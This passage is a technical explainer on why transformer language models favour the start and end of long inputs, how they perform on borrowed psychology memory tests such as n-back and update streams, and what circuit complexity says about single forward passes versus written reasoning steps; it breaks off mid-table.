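Position encodings, which give a network information about word order, can widen the favoured stretch at the end of a text. One of them, ALiBi, which MPT-30B-Instruct uses, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Another, RoPE, rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with their position, so the score depends on the distance between them. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, both encodings give more weight to nearby tokens within a layer, while the mask gives more weight to early tokens across layers. *A Structural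 Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) adds residual connections to this account and predicts broad, often U-shaped profiles of influence by position. These predictions closely match the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset.

Many attention heads (the parallel comparisons within a layer) also put much of their weight on the first few tokens, called attention sinks, even when these carry little meaning. A common explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and every later token can attend to the first one. Weight on an uninformative opening token may not help a model use the first document, so the link to the U-shaped curve needs separate evidence.

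### What training contributes

Some of that evidence comes from an experiment with tasks borrowed from psychology. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One set of models was trained on free recall, which meant reproducing the whole list in any order. A second set was trained on running span, which meant reproducing only the last one to seven items. A third set had to do both tasks for every list.

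Models trained on free recall remembered nearly everything, wherever it was in the list. They tended to begin with the first items, even though the researchers had shuffled the target answers so that the training examples didn't favour that order. Models trained on running span favoured the end of the list. Training on both tasks gave the GPT-2 models a U-shaped accuracy curve in free recall. The Llama model's recall stayed almost perfect, but it now started from either end of the list.

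When the researchers disrupted the attention sinks, the bias toward the start disappeared and free recall got worse, while running span was unaffected. The sinks therefore contribute to the advantage of early items, at least in these models. A recurrent network, which reads from left to right, also tended to start with the first items, but T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, did not. This suggests that one-directional reading is a cause, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

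The free-recall results also limit how much of the effect the architecture can explain. These models had a causal mask and residual connections like any other GPT-2, yet they recalled the middle of the list almost perfectly. The right training can overcome a transformer's initial bias, at least on a list of 64 nouns.

*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the weaker use of material in the middle to long-context training that doesn't teach models that important information can be anywhere. To correct this, it trained Mistral-7B on questions whose answers depended on segments of about 128 tokens within contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The resulting model, FILM-7B, largely overcame the problem.

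The length of the training inputs also matters. Flan-UL2, a model with a bidirectional encoder, varied in accuracy by only 1.9 points across positions in Liu's question-answering task when the input fit within the 2,048 tokens it was trained on. On longer inputs, its accuracy also followed a U-shaped curve.

### How attention thins out as the text grows

A longer text also makes it harder to single out one token at any position. Suppose that one relevant token has an attention score 8 points above each of *n* irrelevant ones, which all score the same. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the relevant token's share of the attention is

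$$\frac{e^8}{e^8+n}, \qquad e^8 \approx 2{,}981$$

Suppose a relevant token's attention score is 8 higher than that of each irrelevant token. After softmax, it gets about 75% of the attention if there are 1,000 irrelevant tokens, 3% if there are 100,000, and 0.3% if there are a million. Its score is as high as before, but the small weights of the other tokens add up.

The relevant token keeps 75% of the attention only if its weight is three times the total weight of the rest, which requires a margin of $\ln(3n)$. For a million irrelevant tokens, that is 14.9 points. A thousand times as much text requires a margin less than twice as large, so the problem looks much more manageable than the drop from 75% to 0.3% suggests.

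The assumption of equal scores is also artificial, because training shapes the queries and keys and can push most irrelevant tokens far below the rest. If 99% of a million irrelevant tokens scored so low that their weights were negligible, only 10,000 would count, and a margin of 8 would give the relevant token a share of 23%. Irrelevant tokens that resemble the relevant one have the opposite effect. If ten of the 1,000 irrelevant tokens score only one point below the relevant one, its share drops from 75% to 20%. This fits the RULER finding that similar sentences do more harm than unrelated essays.

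Liang, Chen and colleagues at Tencent tested the effect of extra text more directly in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026). They trained the company's Hunyuan-A13B model on 200 billion further tokens, mostly from long documents. They planted a sentence in a text, kept the distance from it to the end constant, and added more and more text before it. In the original model, the extra text made the correct answer less probable. After the further training, it made little difference in most cases. The attention heads that copy from the planted sentence had become stronger and more numerous.

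In the basic dilution calculation, the relevant token gets the same share of attention whether it is at the start, middle or end of the text. Dilution can therefore explain why long inputs are harder, but not why performance dips for material in the middle.

However, dilution combined with a position bias helps to explain why the dip appears in some cases and not in others. If being in the middle lowers the relevant token's score by 2 points, the effect depends on its original margin over the irrelevant tokens. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens and an original margin of 8, its share of attention falls from 75% to 29%. With an original margin of 12, it falls only from 99% to 96%. The same bias can thus have a large effect when a model barely picks out the relevant token and a very small one when it does so easily. Trained networks could therefore keep a U-shaped pattern of influence and still retrieve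 well from the middle.

A preference for nearby text can protect against dilution. With an ALiBi penalty of 0.001 per token, the combined weight of the irrelevant tokens levels off at about 1,000, however long the text is. A relevant token near the end then keeps its 75% of the attention, but one 8,000 tokens back loses its whole margin and gets about 0.1%.

### The likeness to human list recall

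When people recall a list in any order, they tend to remember the first items (primacy) and the last items (recency) better than those in the middle. Liu and colleagues noted that their own curve was similar and found this perhaps surprising, because attention can in principle reach any token equally well.

The traditional explanation of the human curve is that people silently repeat the first words while the later ones arrive, and still have the last words in short-term memory when recall begins. If people have to count backwards for half a minute before recalling the list, the recency effect largely disappears but the primacy effect remains, so the two effects have at least partly different causes.

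The same is true of the models that Salvatore and colleagues trained, where disrupting the attention sinks removed primacy but not recency. Each later token can also attend to the first ones again, which loosely resembles silent repetition. But this does nothing to preserve the early items, because the cache holds the keys and values of token 500 as exactly as those of token 1, and neither set fades. A person who can't recall the middle of a list may have lost it, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to use a document that was still in its context. The tasks also differ, since the models in Liu's study answered a question about one document, while people in free recall try to produce the whole list.

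A U-shaped curve is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because many things produce one. Even in untrained networks, a token's influence plotted against its position forms a U, and the four-token example produces the same shape with two layers of arithmetic.

Salvatore and colleagues instead compare the demands on human memory and on language models. Recent information is more likely to be needed again, both in people's surroundings and in text, so a system that adapts to its environment should favour it. When every item matters equally, the best strategy is to start from the beginning of the list, according to theoretical work on human memory. On this view, both curves are sensible responses to similar demands. This could be true even though people and transformers store information in entirely different ways. The training experiments support this view for models, but they show only that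 this mix of demands can produce the curve, not whether it does so in ordinary training on internet text.

### How far the effect persists

In *∞BENCH*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested four models on three tasks with longer inputs, of around 100,000 tokens, and found no consistent link between the position of the answer and the score. GPT-4 did better with early answers when it looked up identifiers, but with late ones when it filled in a missing name in a film script. Position hardly affected Claude 2, and the other two models did best with answers near the end. One steep drop in the middle occurred because the researchers had shortened inputs that were too long by cutting out the centre, which removed the answer. They suspect that weaker use of the middle is specific to certain tasks and models.

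*HELMET* placed the passage with the answer at six depths in inputs of up to 128K tokens. Models mostly did best when the passage was near the end, and they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start. Position bias of some kind is therefore more common than the U-shape.

Further training can weaken the effect in larger models as well. Before its extra training, Hunyuan-A13B gave the correct answer a noticeably lower probability when the planted sentence was 30% to 80% of the way through inputs of 16K to 64K tokens. Liang and colleagues report that training substantially reduced this weakness. Retrieval accuracy reached 100% after 50 billion tokens of training, but the probability of the correct answer kept rising until about 150 billion, so a pass-or-fail test can miss a remaining weakness. The planted sentence was also easy to find by matching words.

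The effect can also appear when models write long texts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Middle in Long-Text Generation*, had Qwen2.5-14B summarize eight scientific papers and rotated their order. Its summaries were less faithful to papers near the middle. The main test used three papers per summary. There, repeating relevant passages at the end of the prompt, with a preference for those from the middle, raised the average consistency score slightly, from 54.1 to 55.3 out of 100.

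Most published scores for the strongest models of 2026 are averages over all positions, so they limit how large a dip in the middle could be but don't show whether there is one. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on the longest MRCR inputs. If the target passages are spread evenly across the text and all the errors fell in the middle third, it would still score about 89% there. Under the same assumptions, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 73.8% overall, would score about 21% in that third. A severe dip in simple recall is therefore no longer inevitable, even at a million tokens, but some recent models could still have one.

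Questions that draw on several passages are harder, because the distance between the passages can matter too. In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) placed two to four relevant documents in a set of 20. GPT-3.5-Turbo and a small MPT model generally did better when the relevant documents were adjacent than when other documents separated them. Prompting these models to reason step by step usually raised their accuracy but did not remove the differences between positions. Summarizing each document first reduced those differences but lowered overall accuracy.

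## Capacity and interference: memory tests borrowed from psychology

Researchers have given language models several memory tests from psychology, including free recall of word lists. Other tests measure how much a person can keep in mind at once, or how much old material interferes with new. In most of these tests, people can no longer see the material when they have to use it. A language model usually still has it in the context window, which makes its scores hard to interpret.

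### The n-back test

In the n-back test, people see letters one at a time and say whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. The table shows a short 2-back sequence, and its last row gives the answers of someone who does 1-back by mistake.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | T | K | T | R | M | M | R | M |
| Letter two places back | none | none | T | K | T | R | M | M |
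| Correct answer | no | no | match | no | no | no | no | match |
| Answer under the 1-back rule | no | no | no | no | no | match | no | no |

The sixth and seventh letters are lures. The M repeats the letter one place back, and the R repeats the letter three places back, so a person who remembers the letters but confuses their places will answer "match". After every letter, people also have to drop the oldest one and move the others back a place, so they have to manipulate the letters as well as store them. Most people do much worse at 3-back.

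The percentage of correct answers can mislead, because a standard sequence of 24 letters contains only eight matches, and someone who always says "no" gets 67%. Researchers therefore often use a measure called sensitivity:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of matches that a person reports, the false alarm rate is the share of non-matches that they report as matches, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Someone who says "match" to 69% of the matches and 31% of the non-matches has a d′ of about 1.

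### ChatGPT's limit of three

In 2023, Gong and colleagues gave the *n*-back test to GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, with 50 sequences for each *n* from one to three. They defined a model's capacity as the *n* at which its d′ drops to around 1. GPT-3.5 reached that point at 3-back, both in the basic version and when it received feedback or had to explain its answers. Gong and colleagues concluded that its capacity was strikingly similar to people's and might reflect a basic constraint of the architecture.

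This result is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 did far better in the same study, although the researchers did not test it beyond 3-back because of the cost. The version with explanations is also weak evidence about written reasoning, because the prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, so an explanation could not help with the letter it was about.

### Models that did a different task

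A low score can also mean that a model has misunderstood the instructions. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) used the same letter sequences but had each model name the two letters it was comparing, as in "a and k are different". The second letter shows which task the model is doing.

Qwen 1.5 14B, one of the weakest models Hu and Lewis tested, named the correct letter 9% of the time in 2-back. It almost always named the previous letter instead, so it was doing 1-back nearly perfectly. In the eight-letter example above, the 1-back rule still gives five correct answers, so a model that follows it can look like one with a poor memory. Hu and Lewis also gave this model ten short practice sequences and corrected its mistakes, but it never got two in a row right.

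GPT-3.5 was in a middle group, naming the correct letter 51% of the time in 2-back and 43% in 3-back. Hu and Lewis examined Gemma 2 27B as the representative of this group. It began 2-back sequences with the right task but had mostly switched to 1-back by the second half. When they replaced its earlier answers with 1-back answers, it became more likely to keep doing 1-back. Its own mistakes can therefore lead it to do the wrong task, which is a different problem from lacking the capacity to hold the letters.

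The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the correct letter 100%, 99% and 93% of the time in 1-, 2- and 3-back. Hu and Lewis then tested it up to 10-back and found that its accuracy declined gradually, with no sudden drop around 3- or 4-back. The model did better when the prompt began with worked examples of every level from 1-back upwards.

| Llama 3.1 70B | 8-back | 9-back | 10-back |
|---|---|---|---|
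| Correct letter named | 75.3% | 66.1% | 57.1% |
| Correct answer | 83.3% | 78.3% | 71.9% |
| Correct letter named, with worked examples | 79.8% | 80.2% | 71.7% |
| Correct answer, with worked examples | 90.1% | 90.1% | 84.8% |

The 10-back scores are less impressive than they look. The percentages are consistent with scoring all 24 letters, including the first ten, for which the model only has to say that there is no letter to compare. A model that always answered "different" would get 66.7%, not far below 71.9%. The letters the model named are better evidence. When given worked examples, it must have named the correct letter for at least 51% of the remaining positions, even if it got all of the first ten right. Random guessing among 20 letters would give 5%.

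Misunderstanding the task therefore explains much of the poor performance of weak models, but not why a model that clearly understands it still gets worse as *n* grows.

### Spread-out attention or competing letters

One explanation is that attention becomes too thinly spread. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, trained very small transformers on n-back from scratch. Their main model had a single layer with a single attention head. They measured the spread of its attention by the entropy

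$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{24}\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. If every position put all its attention on one letter, *H* would be zero. It rose with *n*, while accuracy fell. Gong and Zhang suggested that this spread might cause the limit in large models too, but cautioned against direct comparisons. Most of their versions with more layers or heads scored over 95% at every *n* they tried.

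Two years later, *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested this explanation on 15 pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. Misunderstanding the task was not the main cause, because another n-back rule fitted the answers better in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models at 4-back or above. In 2-back, the models answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures one place off and 4% of other non-matches.

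When a model missed a match, the attention heads that matter most for the task were attending to the wrong place in only 7% to 16% of cases, fewer than we would expect if spread-out attention caused these errors. In lure errors, attention was usually on the lure, but this is normal for a head that attends to earlier copies of the current letter. The model then has to take into account that the copy is in the wrong position. A simple classifier could detect this from the model's internal vectors almost perfectly, but the model's answers barely reflected it.

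Gong also changed the models' computation directly. Sharpening the attention of the most important heads raised d′ by only about 0.05, while removing half of the information about the letters at the other earlier positions raised it by 0.60. In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, removing this information raised d′ at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38. The method is useful only for diagnosing the problem, not fixing it, because it requires knowing in advance which letter is the right one.

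This intervention is stronger evidence than the classifier, which shows that the information is present but not that the model could easily use it. Together they make a good case that other letters interfere with the decision, at least in models of this size. They also count against the idea that transformers have a built-in limit of three. Small two-layer transformers trained on the task showed no such decline up to 6-back if they had a suitable way of representing position.

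### Memory tests on the models of 2026

Recent models do much better on the standard tests. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Qwen3 reasoning models, on ten memory tasks. The models scored near-perfectly on all ten, including 1- to 3-back and repeating digits in reverse order. In the ordinary digit span test, people remembered 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated lists of 20, the longest in the test. This held for models with and without written reasoning.

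Asking the models to imitate people did not change their digit span scores. The scores became more human-like when Wang and colleagues made the models answer from a store limited to four short summaries, but the pattern of errors still differed. After one wrong digit, people also got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 94% for models using the store.

Video is harder for models. In an n-back test with scenes and actions from video clips, *M³Eval* (2026) found that models in general did far worse than people, and many scored only slightly above chance. GPT-5.4 did best. Unlike people's accuracy, the models' accuracy did not fall as *n* grew, but it dropped sharply as the number of different scenes or actions increased. *M³Eval* attributes this drop to an inability to filter out irrelevant memories. Trouble recognizing the scenes could also contribute, since more kinds of scene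 are harder to tell apart.

### What a capacity limit can mean when nothing disappears

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* that n-back doesn't test working memory in language models, because the answer stays in the context, where the model can look it up. Most people would likewise have little trouble with 3-back, or even 10-back, if they had the whole sequence printed on a sheet of paper.

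The objection is right about storage, since all 24 letters stay in the cache. A drop in performance at 3-back therefore can't mean that the model has room for only three. For the same reason, neither n-back nor digit span can show whether a model holds information only briefly. Digit span shows how many items a model can reproduce from its context, and 20 is well above the three to five chunks usually given as the limit for people.

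A model could still be limited in how it uses what it has stored. Some theories of human working memory similarly hold that items remain available but compete when a person needs one of them, and Gong's results fit this view. Capacity would then be the amount of competition a system can handle before it makes mistakes, and the number of items would be only a rough measure of it.

### When old values get in the way

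In psychology, proactive interference occurs when earlier information disrupts the recall of newer information. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, test language models for it with a stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque", "tools: plunger" and "visual art: Pollock". The stream mixes entries from 46 categories, or keys, each of which receives between 3 and 400 values. At the end, the model must give the latest value for every key.

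Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of updates *u*:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a - b\,\log_2 u$$

Each doubling of the number of updates therefore lowers accuracy by about the same number of points, whether from 3 to 6 or from 200 to 400. A model that falls from 100% at 3 updates to zero at 400 loses about 14 points per doubling. Nearly all the mid-sized models fell to zero by 400 updates. The largest ones still had relatively high accuracy at that point, so the claim that they decline towards zero is an extrapolation.

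With few updates, wrong answers were mostly values that came just before the latest one. With more updates, models increasingly gave much older values, and eventually words that had never appeared in the stream. Larger models lost less accuracy, while the size of the context window made no significant difference.

More updates also make the text longer, and length alone can hurt performance. To rule this out, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and asked about only some of the keys. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it had to track two keys but scored below 5% with all 46, so length is not the whole explanation. It is less clear that interference explains the drop, because the number of outdated values for each key also stayed the same. Only the number of keys the model had to track changed, which makes this closer to a test of capacity.

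People suffer from proactive interference too, but Wang and Sun cite earlier experiments in which it levels off after a certain number of old values. The usual explanation is that people detach outdated values from a key before they store the new one. The comparison is between how interference grows in people and in models, not how well they perform overall, since someone who can hold about four items could hardly track 46 changing ones.

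People can also forget on instruction to some extent, but telling the models to forget all earlier values of a key raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and many of their errors were now values from just before the instruction. The researchers got better results by inserting a question about the current values and a made-up answer, followed by what looked like a new task. With this added text, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. The old values were still in the cache, so the added text must have changed how the model used them.

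Written reasoning made little difference. In three of four comparisons, the reasoning model did no better than its ordinary counterpart, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 beyond 12 updates. The models could start writing only after the whole stream had arrived, whereas a person can update their memory after each entry. The reasoning models ran out of output space on longer streams, so the researchers tested them only up to about 100 updates.

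All of these tests ended in May 2025, and newer models may resist interference better. The nine models in Wang and colleagues' study were nearly perfect at tracking people who move from city to city, which is a small version of the same problem. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on MRCR also suggest better resistance, but that test has only eight competing passages, while the hardest streams have hundreds of old values for each key.

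Of these tests, the update stream is the most clearly relevant to two features of working memory, loss through interference and the ability to replace an old value with a new one. The models of early 2025 did poorly on both when there were many updates.

### Thinking of a number without saying it

Huang and colleagues wanted a test whose answer does not appear in the context. They asked a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After a fixed reply confirming that it had, they asked whether the number was, for example, 4. They repeated this 200 times for each of the ten numbers, each time in a new conversation.

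Suppose that a person who plays this game honestly thinks of 7 in 60% of games and of 3 in the rest. They will say yes to 7 in 60% of the games where someone asks about it, and yes to 3 in 40%. The shares always add up to one, whatever the person's favourite numbers are:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{question about } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{number} = i) = 1$$

For seven of the 17 models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, the sum was zero because they answered "no" for every number. The sum was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.205 for o3-mini. Three models came close to one: Llama 3.1 8B (0.98), an August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085), and Llama 3.1 405B (1.195).

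A model can get a sum of one without choosing a number, for example by saying yes to every question with a probability of 10%. GPT-4o's result seems to be a coincidence of this kind. When the range was 1 to 3, its sum was 2.18, so it often said yes to different numbers in different conversations, and when the range was 1 to 30, its sum was zero. The text before the question was also identical each time, so a standard transformer would have had the same cache, including any number stored there. If GPT-4o had stored a number there, it should have said yes to that number almost every time, but it said yes to 7 in 60.5% of cases, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%.

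In a second game, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a stable hidden choice. But the model still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when they told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, so most of the failures seem to have another cause.

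The number game is more convincing, but it shows something narrower than a lack of working memory. The results suggest that these models did not commit to a number, but they don't show that models are unable to carry a computed result forward without writing it. A model that fails to keep an intermediate result, such as 760 in 38 × 27, can work it out again from the text, but it can't recover a free choice it hasn't stored. The architecture would allow a model to encode such a choice in the cache, but training to predict text does little to encourage this when any number would fit.

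If a reasoning model privately writes "I'll take 4" in a trace that the user can't see, and the software keeps that trace in the context, the model only has to look up the number when the question comes. In the number game, the fixed reply left no room for such a note before the question. Notes made a large difference in Huang and colleagues' third test, a magic trick. The model had to think of four numbers, rearrange and discard them according to instructions, and name two that should match at the end. Without written reasoning, no model succeeded in more than 26% of attempts, and most succeeded in fewer than 6%. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 attempts and o3-mini in 96.7%, because they could write the numbers down and update them.

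Huang and colleagues call this a way around the problem, because they define working memory as holding information without expressing it. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) also argues that language agents need a private working memory. In hangman, the host has to settle on a word before the guessing starts. But private memory can still be written text, as long as the other player can't see it. Hidden notes are enough for a fair game of hangman. In the magic trick, written notes also let the models change what they had stored and carry it from one step to the next.

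## What one pass can compute, and what written steps add

Written notes let a model store results and take more steps in a row. Without them, a chain of dependent steps can't be longer than the number of layers. But a network can often do in parallel what people do one step at a time, so this limit alone doesn't show which problems are out of reach. For example, a person adds up 1,000 numbers one after another, but 500 people could add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Complexity theory studies which problems can be sped up this way.

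### Circuits and their depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that turns input bits into an output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth is also the number of rounds the circuit needs if gates work in parallel. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for every length *n* and ask how size and depth grow with *n*.

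Four classes of problem matter most for transformers. "Polynomial" means the number of gates or steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

| Class | Problems it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Those that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates | Adding two *n*-digit numbers |
| TC0 | The same, with majority gates as well | Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers |
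| NC1 | Those that circuits of polynomial size can solve with two-input gates and a depth that grows like log *n* | Tracking five objects through *n* rearrangements |
| P | Those that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Working out the output of any given circuit |

The parity problem, deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, shows what majority gates add. If some inputs of a majority gate are fixed at 0 or 1, the gate tests whether the string contains at least *k* 1s, for any chosen *k*. A circuit can run this test for every *k* at once. "At least 3" and "not at least 4" together mean "exactly 3", and a final OR gate checks whether any odd number is the exact count. This takes four rounds for a string of any length.

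Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size provably cannot compute parity without majority gates, so AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0. Each class in the table contains the one above it, but nobody has proved that NC1, or even P, is larger than TC0. Most complexity theorists believe that both are.

### Why one forward pass stays within TC0

Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the basic method for proving that transformers stay within TC0, which is to replace each part of the network with a circuit. The method assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that every number inside the network has on the order of log *n* bits, where *n* is the input length.

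Comparing a query with a key takes multiplications and additions of short numbers, which circuits of constant depth can do. The softmax also needs exponentials and a division, which these circuits can compute too. Attention then forms a weighted sum over up to *n* positions, and adding that many numbers in constant depth is the step that requires majority gates. The small network at each position needs only a few more multiplications and additions. The circuit processes all positions in parallel, so a longer input makes it wider but no deeper.

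If the circuit for one layer has a depth of 20, the circuit for 32 layers has a depth of 640, whether the prompt has ten tokens or a million. One forward pass can therefore solve only problems in TC0. The argument holds for any weights, so training cannot take a network of fixed depth beyond this limit.

The assumption about precision is a compromise. With unlimited precision, a single number could encode the whole input, which is impossible on a real computer. With a fixed number of bits, attention can't spread evenly over a long enough text, because each token's weight of 1/*n* eventually rounds to zero. About log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits for a million tokens, are enough to number the positions.

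Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number, however long the input is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that fixed precision keeps a single pass within AC0, so it can't even compute parity on long enough inputs. They also found a gap in earlier proofs of the TC0 limit, which added up all the numbers exactly and rounded once at the end, whereas computers round after each addition. They proved the limit with rounding at each step for fixed-point numbers but left the general floating-point case open.

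### Tracking five objects

Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and somebody rearranges them several times. Which cup ends up in first place?

| Move | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Shift every cup one place right, the last one to the front | E C B A D |
| Swap places 2 and 5 | E D B A C |
| Swap places 1 and 4 | A D B E C |

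A model tracking five cups as they are rearranged needs very little computation per step if it writes down the arrangement after each move. It attends to the latest arrangement and the next move, then looks up the result. There are 120 arrangements of five cups and 120 possible rearrangements, so a table of 14,400 entries covers every case. The same table works for a series of any length.

In a single pass, the model has to combine all the moves within its layers. Any two consecutive moves amount to one rearrangement, so the network can merge neighbouring moves in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces 1,000 moves to one in ten rounds. Each doubling of the series adds a round, so a long enough series needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers provides.

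Some problems may have a faster method. When a model adds up numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by 7, the order of the numbers doesn't matter, so a circuit can count how often each one occurs. Order does matter when the model tracks objects as they are rearranged. Shortcuts of constant depth still exist for four objects or fewer, but five seem to be too many. David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC1 can be recast as one about rearranging five objects, so a transformer of fixed depth that could track them through any number of moves would show that TC0 equals NC1.

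Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on this problem, using freshly generated random examples. Models trained to give only the final answer mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five numbers. Models trained to write each intermediate arrangement could solve the task.

Written steps also give a model more to learn from during training, which could explain the difference. To test this, the researchers trained a third group to predict the arrangement after every move but did not let these models read their predictions back. These models received the same extra information but still did not solve the task well, so the benefit must come largely from feeding the results back into the network. The third group did do well, however, on sums modulo 7, a task in TC0, at moderate lengths even with few layers.

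### How much power a given number of steps adds

Li and colleagues also prove that if a circuit with *T* gates can solve a problem, a constant-depth transformer can solve it by writing *T* tokens, provided that *T* is polynomial in *n*. The transformer needs only a fixed number of bits of precision and vectors whose length grows like log *n*.

In the proof, each written token is the output of one gate. Take a circuit that reverses the first input bit and then combines the result with the second through an AND gate. For the inputs 0 and 1, the transformer writes 1 for the NOT gate. It then attends to the second input and to the token it has just written, both of which are 1, and writes 1 again. The depth of the circuit no longer matters, because every written result re-enters the network at the bottom layer. (This is why the proof doesn't extend to filler tokens such as dots, which hold no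 result.)

In the proof, the position encodings store the circuit's wiring. Each one specifies the next gate's type and inputs. A different input length can therefore require a different network. This is a weakness of the result as a description of real models, because people use the same model for short and long prompts.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove similar results for a single network that handles every length. If CoT(*t*(*n*)) is the class of problems that transformers can solve with *t*(*n*) written steps, then

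$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}\bigl(t(n)^2 + n^2\bigr)$$

where TIME(*t*(*n*)) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in on the order of *t*(*n*) steps. The tilde means that the formula ignores logarithmic factors. On the left, each step of the machine costs the transformer one token. The squares on the right appear because a machine that simulates the transformer has to go through all earlier tokens for every new one.

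| Written steps | What transformers can solve | Steps for *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | 0 |
| About log *n* | At most problems that need a logarithmic amount of memory | 10 |
| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking five objects | 1,000 |
| About *n*² | Also whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links | 1,000,000 |
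| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P | depends on the problem |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because a circuit can cover every possible scratchpad in parallel. If a model writes ten tokens and has two choices for each, there are 1,024 possible scratchpads. A circuit can contain a copy of the network for each one, check which scratchpad the model would have written, and output the answer from that copy. Covering log₂ *n* tokens takes *n* copies, which keeps the circuit polynomial in size, but covering 1,000 tokens would take about 10³⁰¹ copies. Using this argument, Li and colleagues show that logarithmically many steps leave their transformers within AC0 or TC0, depending on the precision. Merrill and Sabharwal, whose bound is looser, know of no concrete reasoning problem for which so few steps would help.

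The constructive half of their result, on the left of the formula, assumes a transformer that differs from a standard one in three ways. Its attention heads average over the highest-scoring positions and ignore all others. Each position can attend only to earlier positions, not also to itself as in an ordinary decoder. The layers can normalize selected parts of a vector, while standard layers normalize all of it. The limits on the right of the formula hold with or without these changes.

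### How written tokens can stand in for a tape

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite set of internal states. The machine can overwrite a square, which a transformer can't do with a token. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer instead writes a log of changes, in which each token contains the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved.

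| Step | Square under the head | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a | right |
| 2 | 1 | b | left |
| 3 | 0 | c | right |
| 4 | 1 | to be decided | to be decided |

At step 4, the transformer has to determine which symbol is under the head. It first adds up the moves, +1 − 1 + 1, which puts the head over square 1. Then it finds the most recent step at which the head was there, step 2, and reads the symbol written at that step, b. From that symbol and the machine's current state, it can look up what the machine does next. People can work out the current text of a document from its edit history in the same way.

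Attention can't directly add up the tape head's moves because it computes averages. If the tape head is one square to the right of its starting point at both step 2 and step 4, the average move (the total divided by the step number) is 1/2 at step 2 and 1/4 at step 4. Merrill and Sabharwal pair each average with 1 divided by the step number, which gives (1/2, 1/2) and (1/4, 1/4). These pairs point in the same direction, so they become identical when the network scales them to the same length. Attention can then match the two steps exactly.

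The construction depends on finding the latest entry among many outdated ones. Wang and Sun tested this with streams of updates, and the accuracy of language models in early 2025 fell steadily as the number of old values grew. A proof can assume perfect retrieval because the weights can be chosen to provide it, but a trained model that kept a long log of changes would probably make mistakes.

### The fewest steps that will do

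These constructions show how many steps are enough for a problem, but a shorter scratchpad might also work. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum scratchpad lengths for four problems, using a model in which each attention head attends only to the highest-scoring position.

| Problem | Minimum number of written steps grows at least like | Length of the best scratchpad they give |
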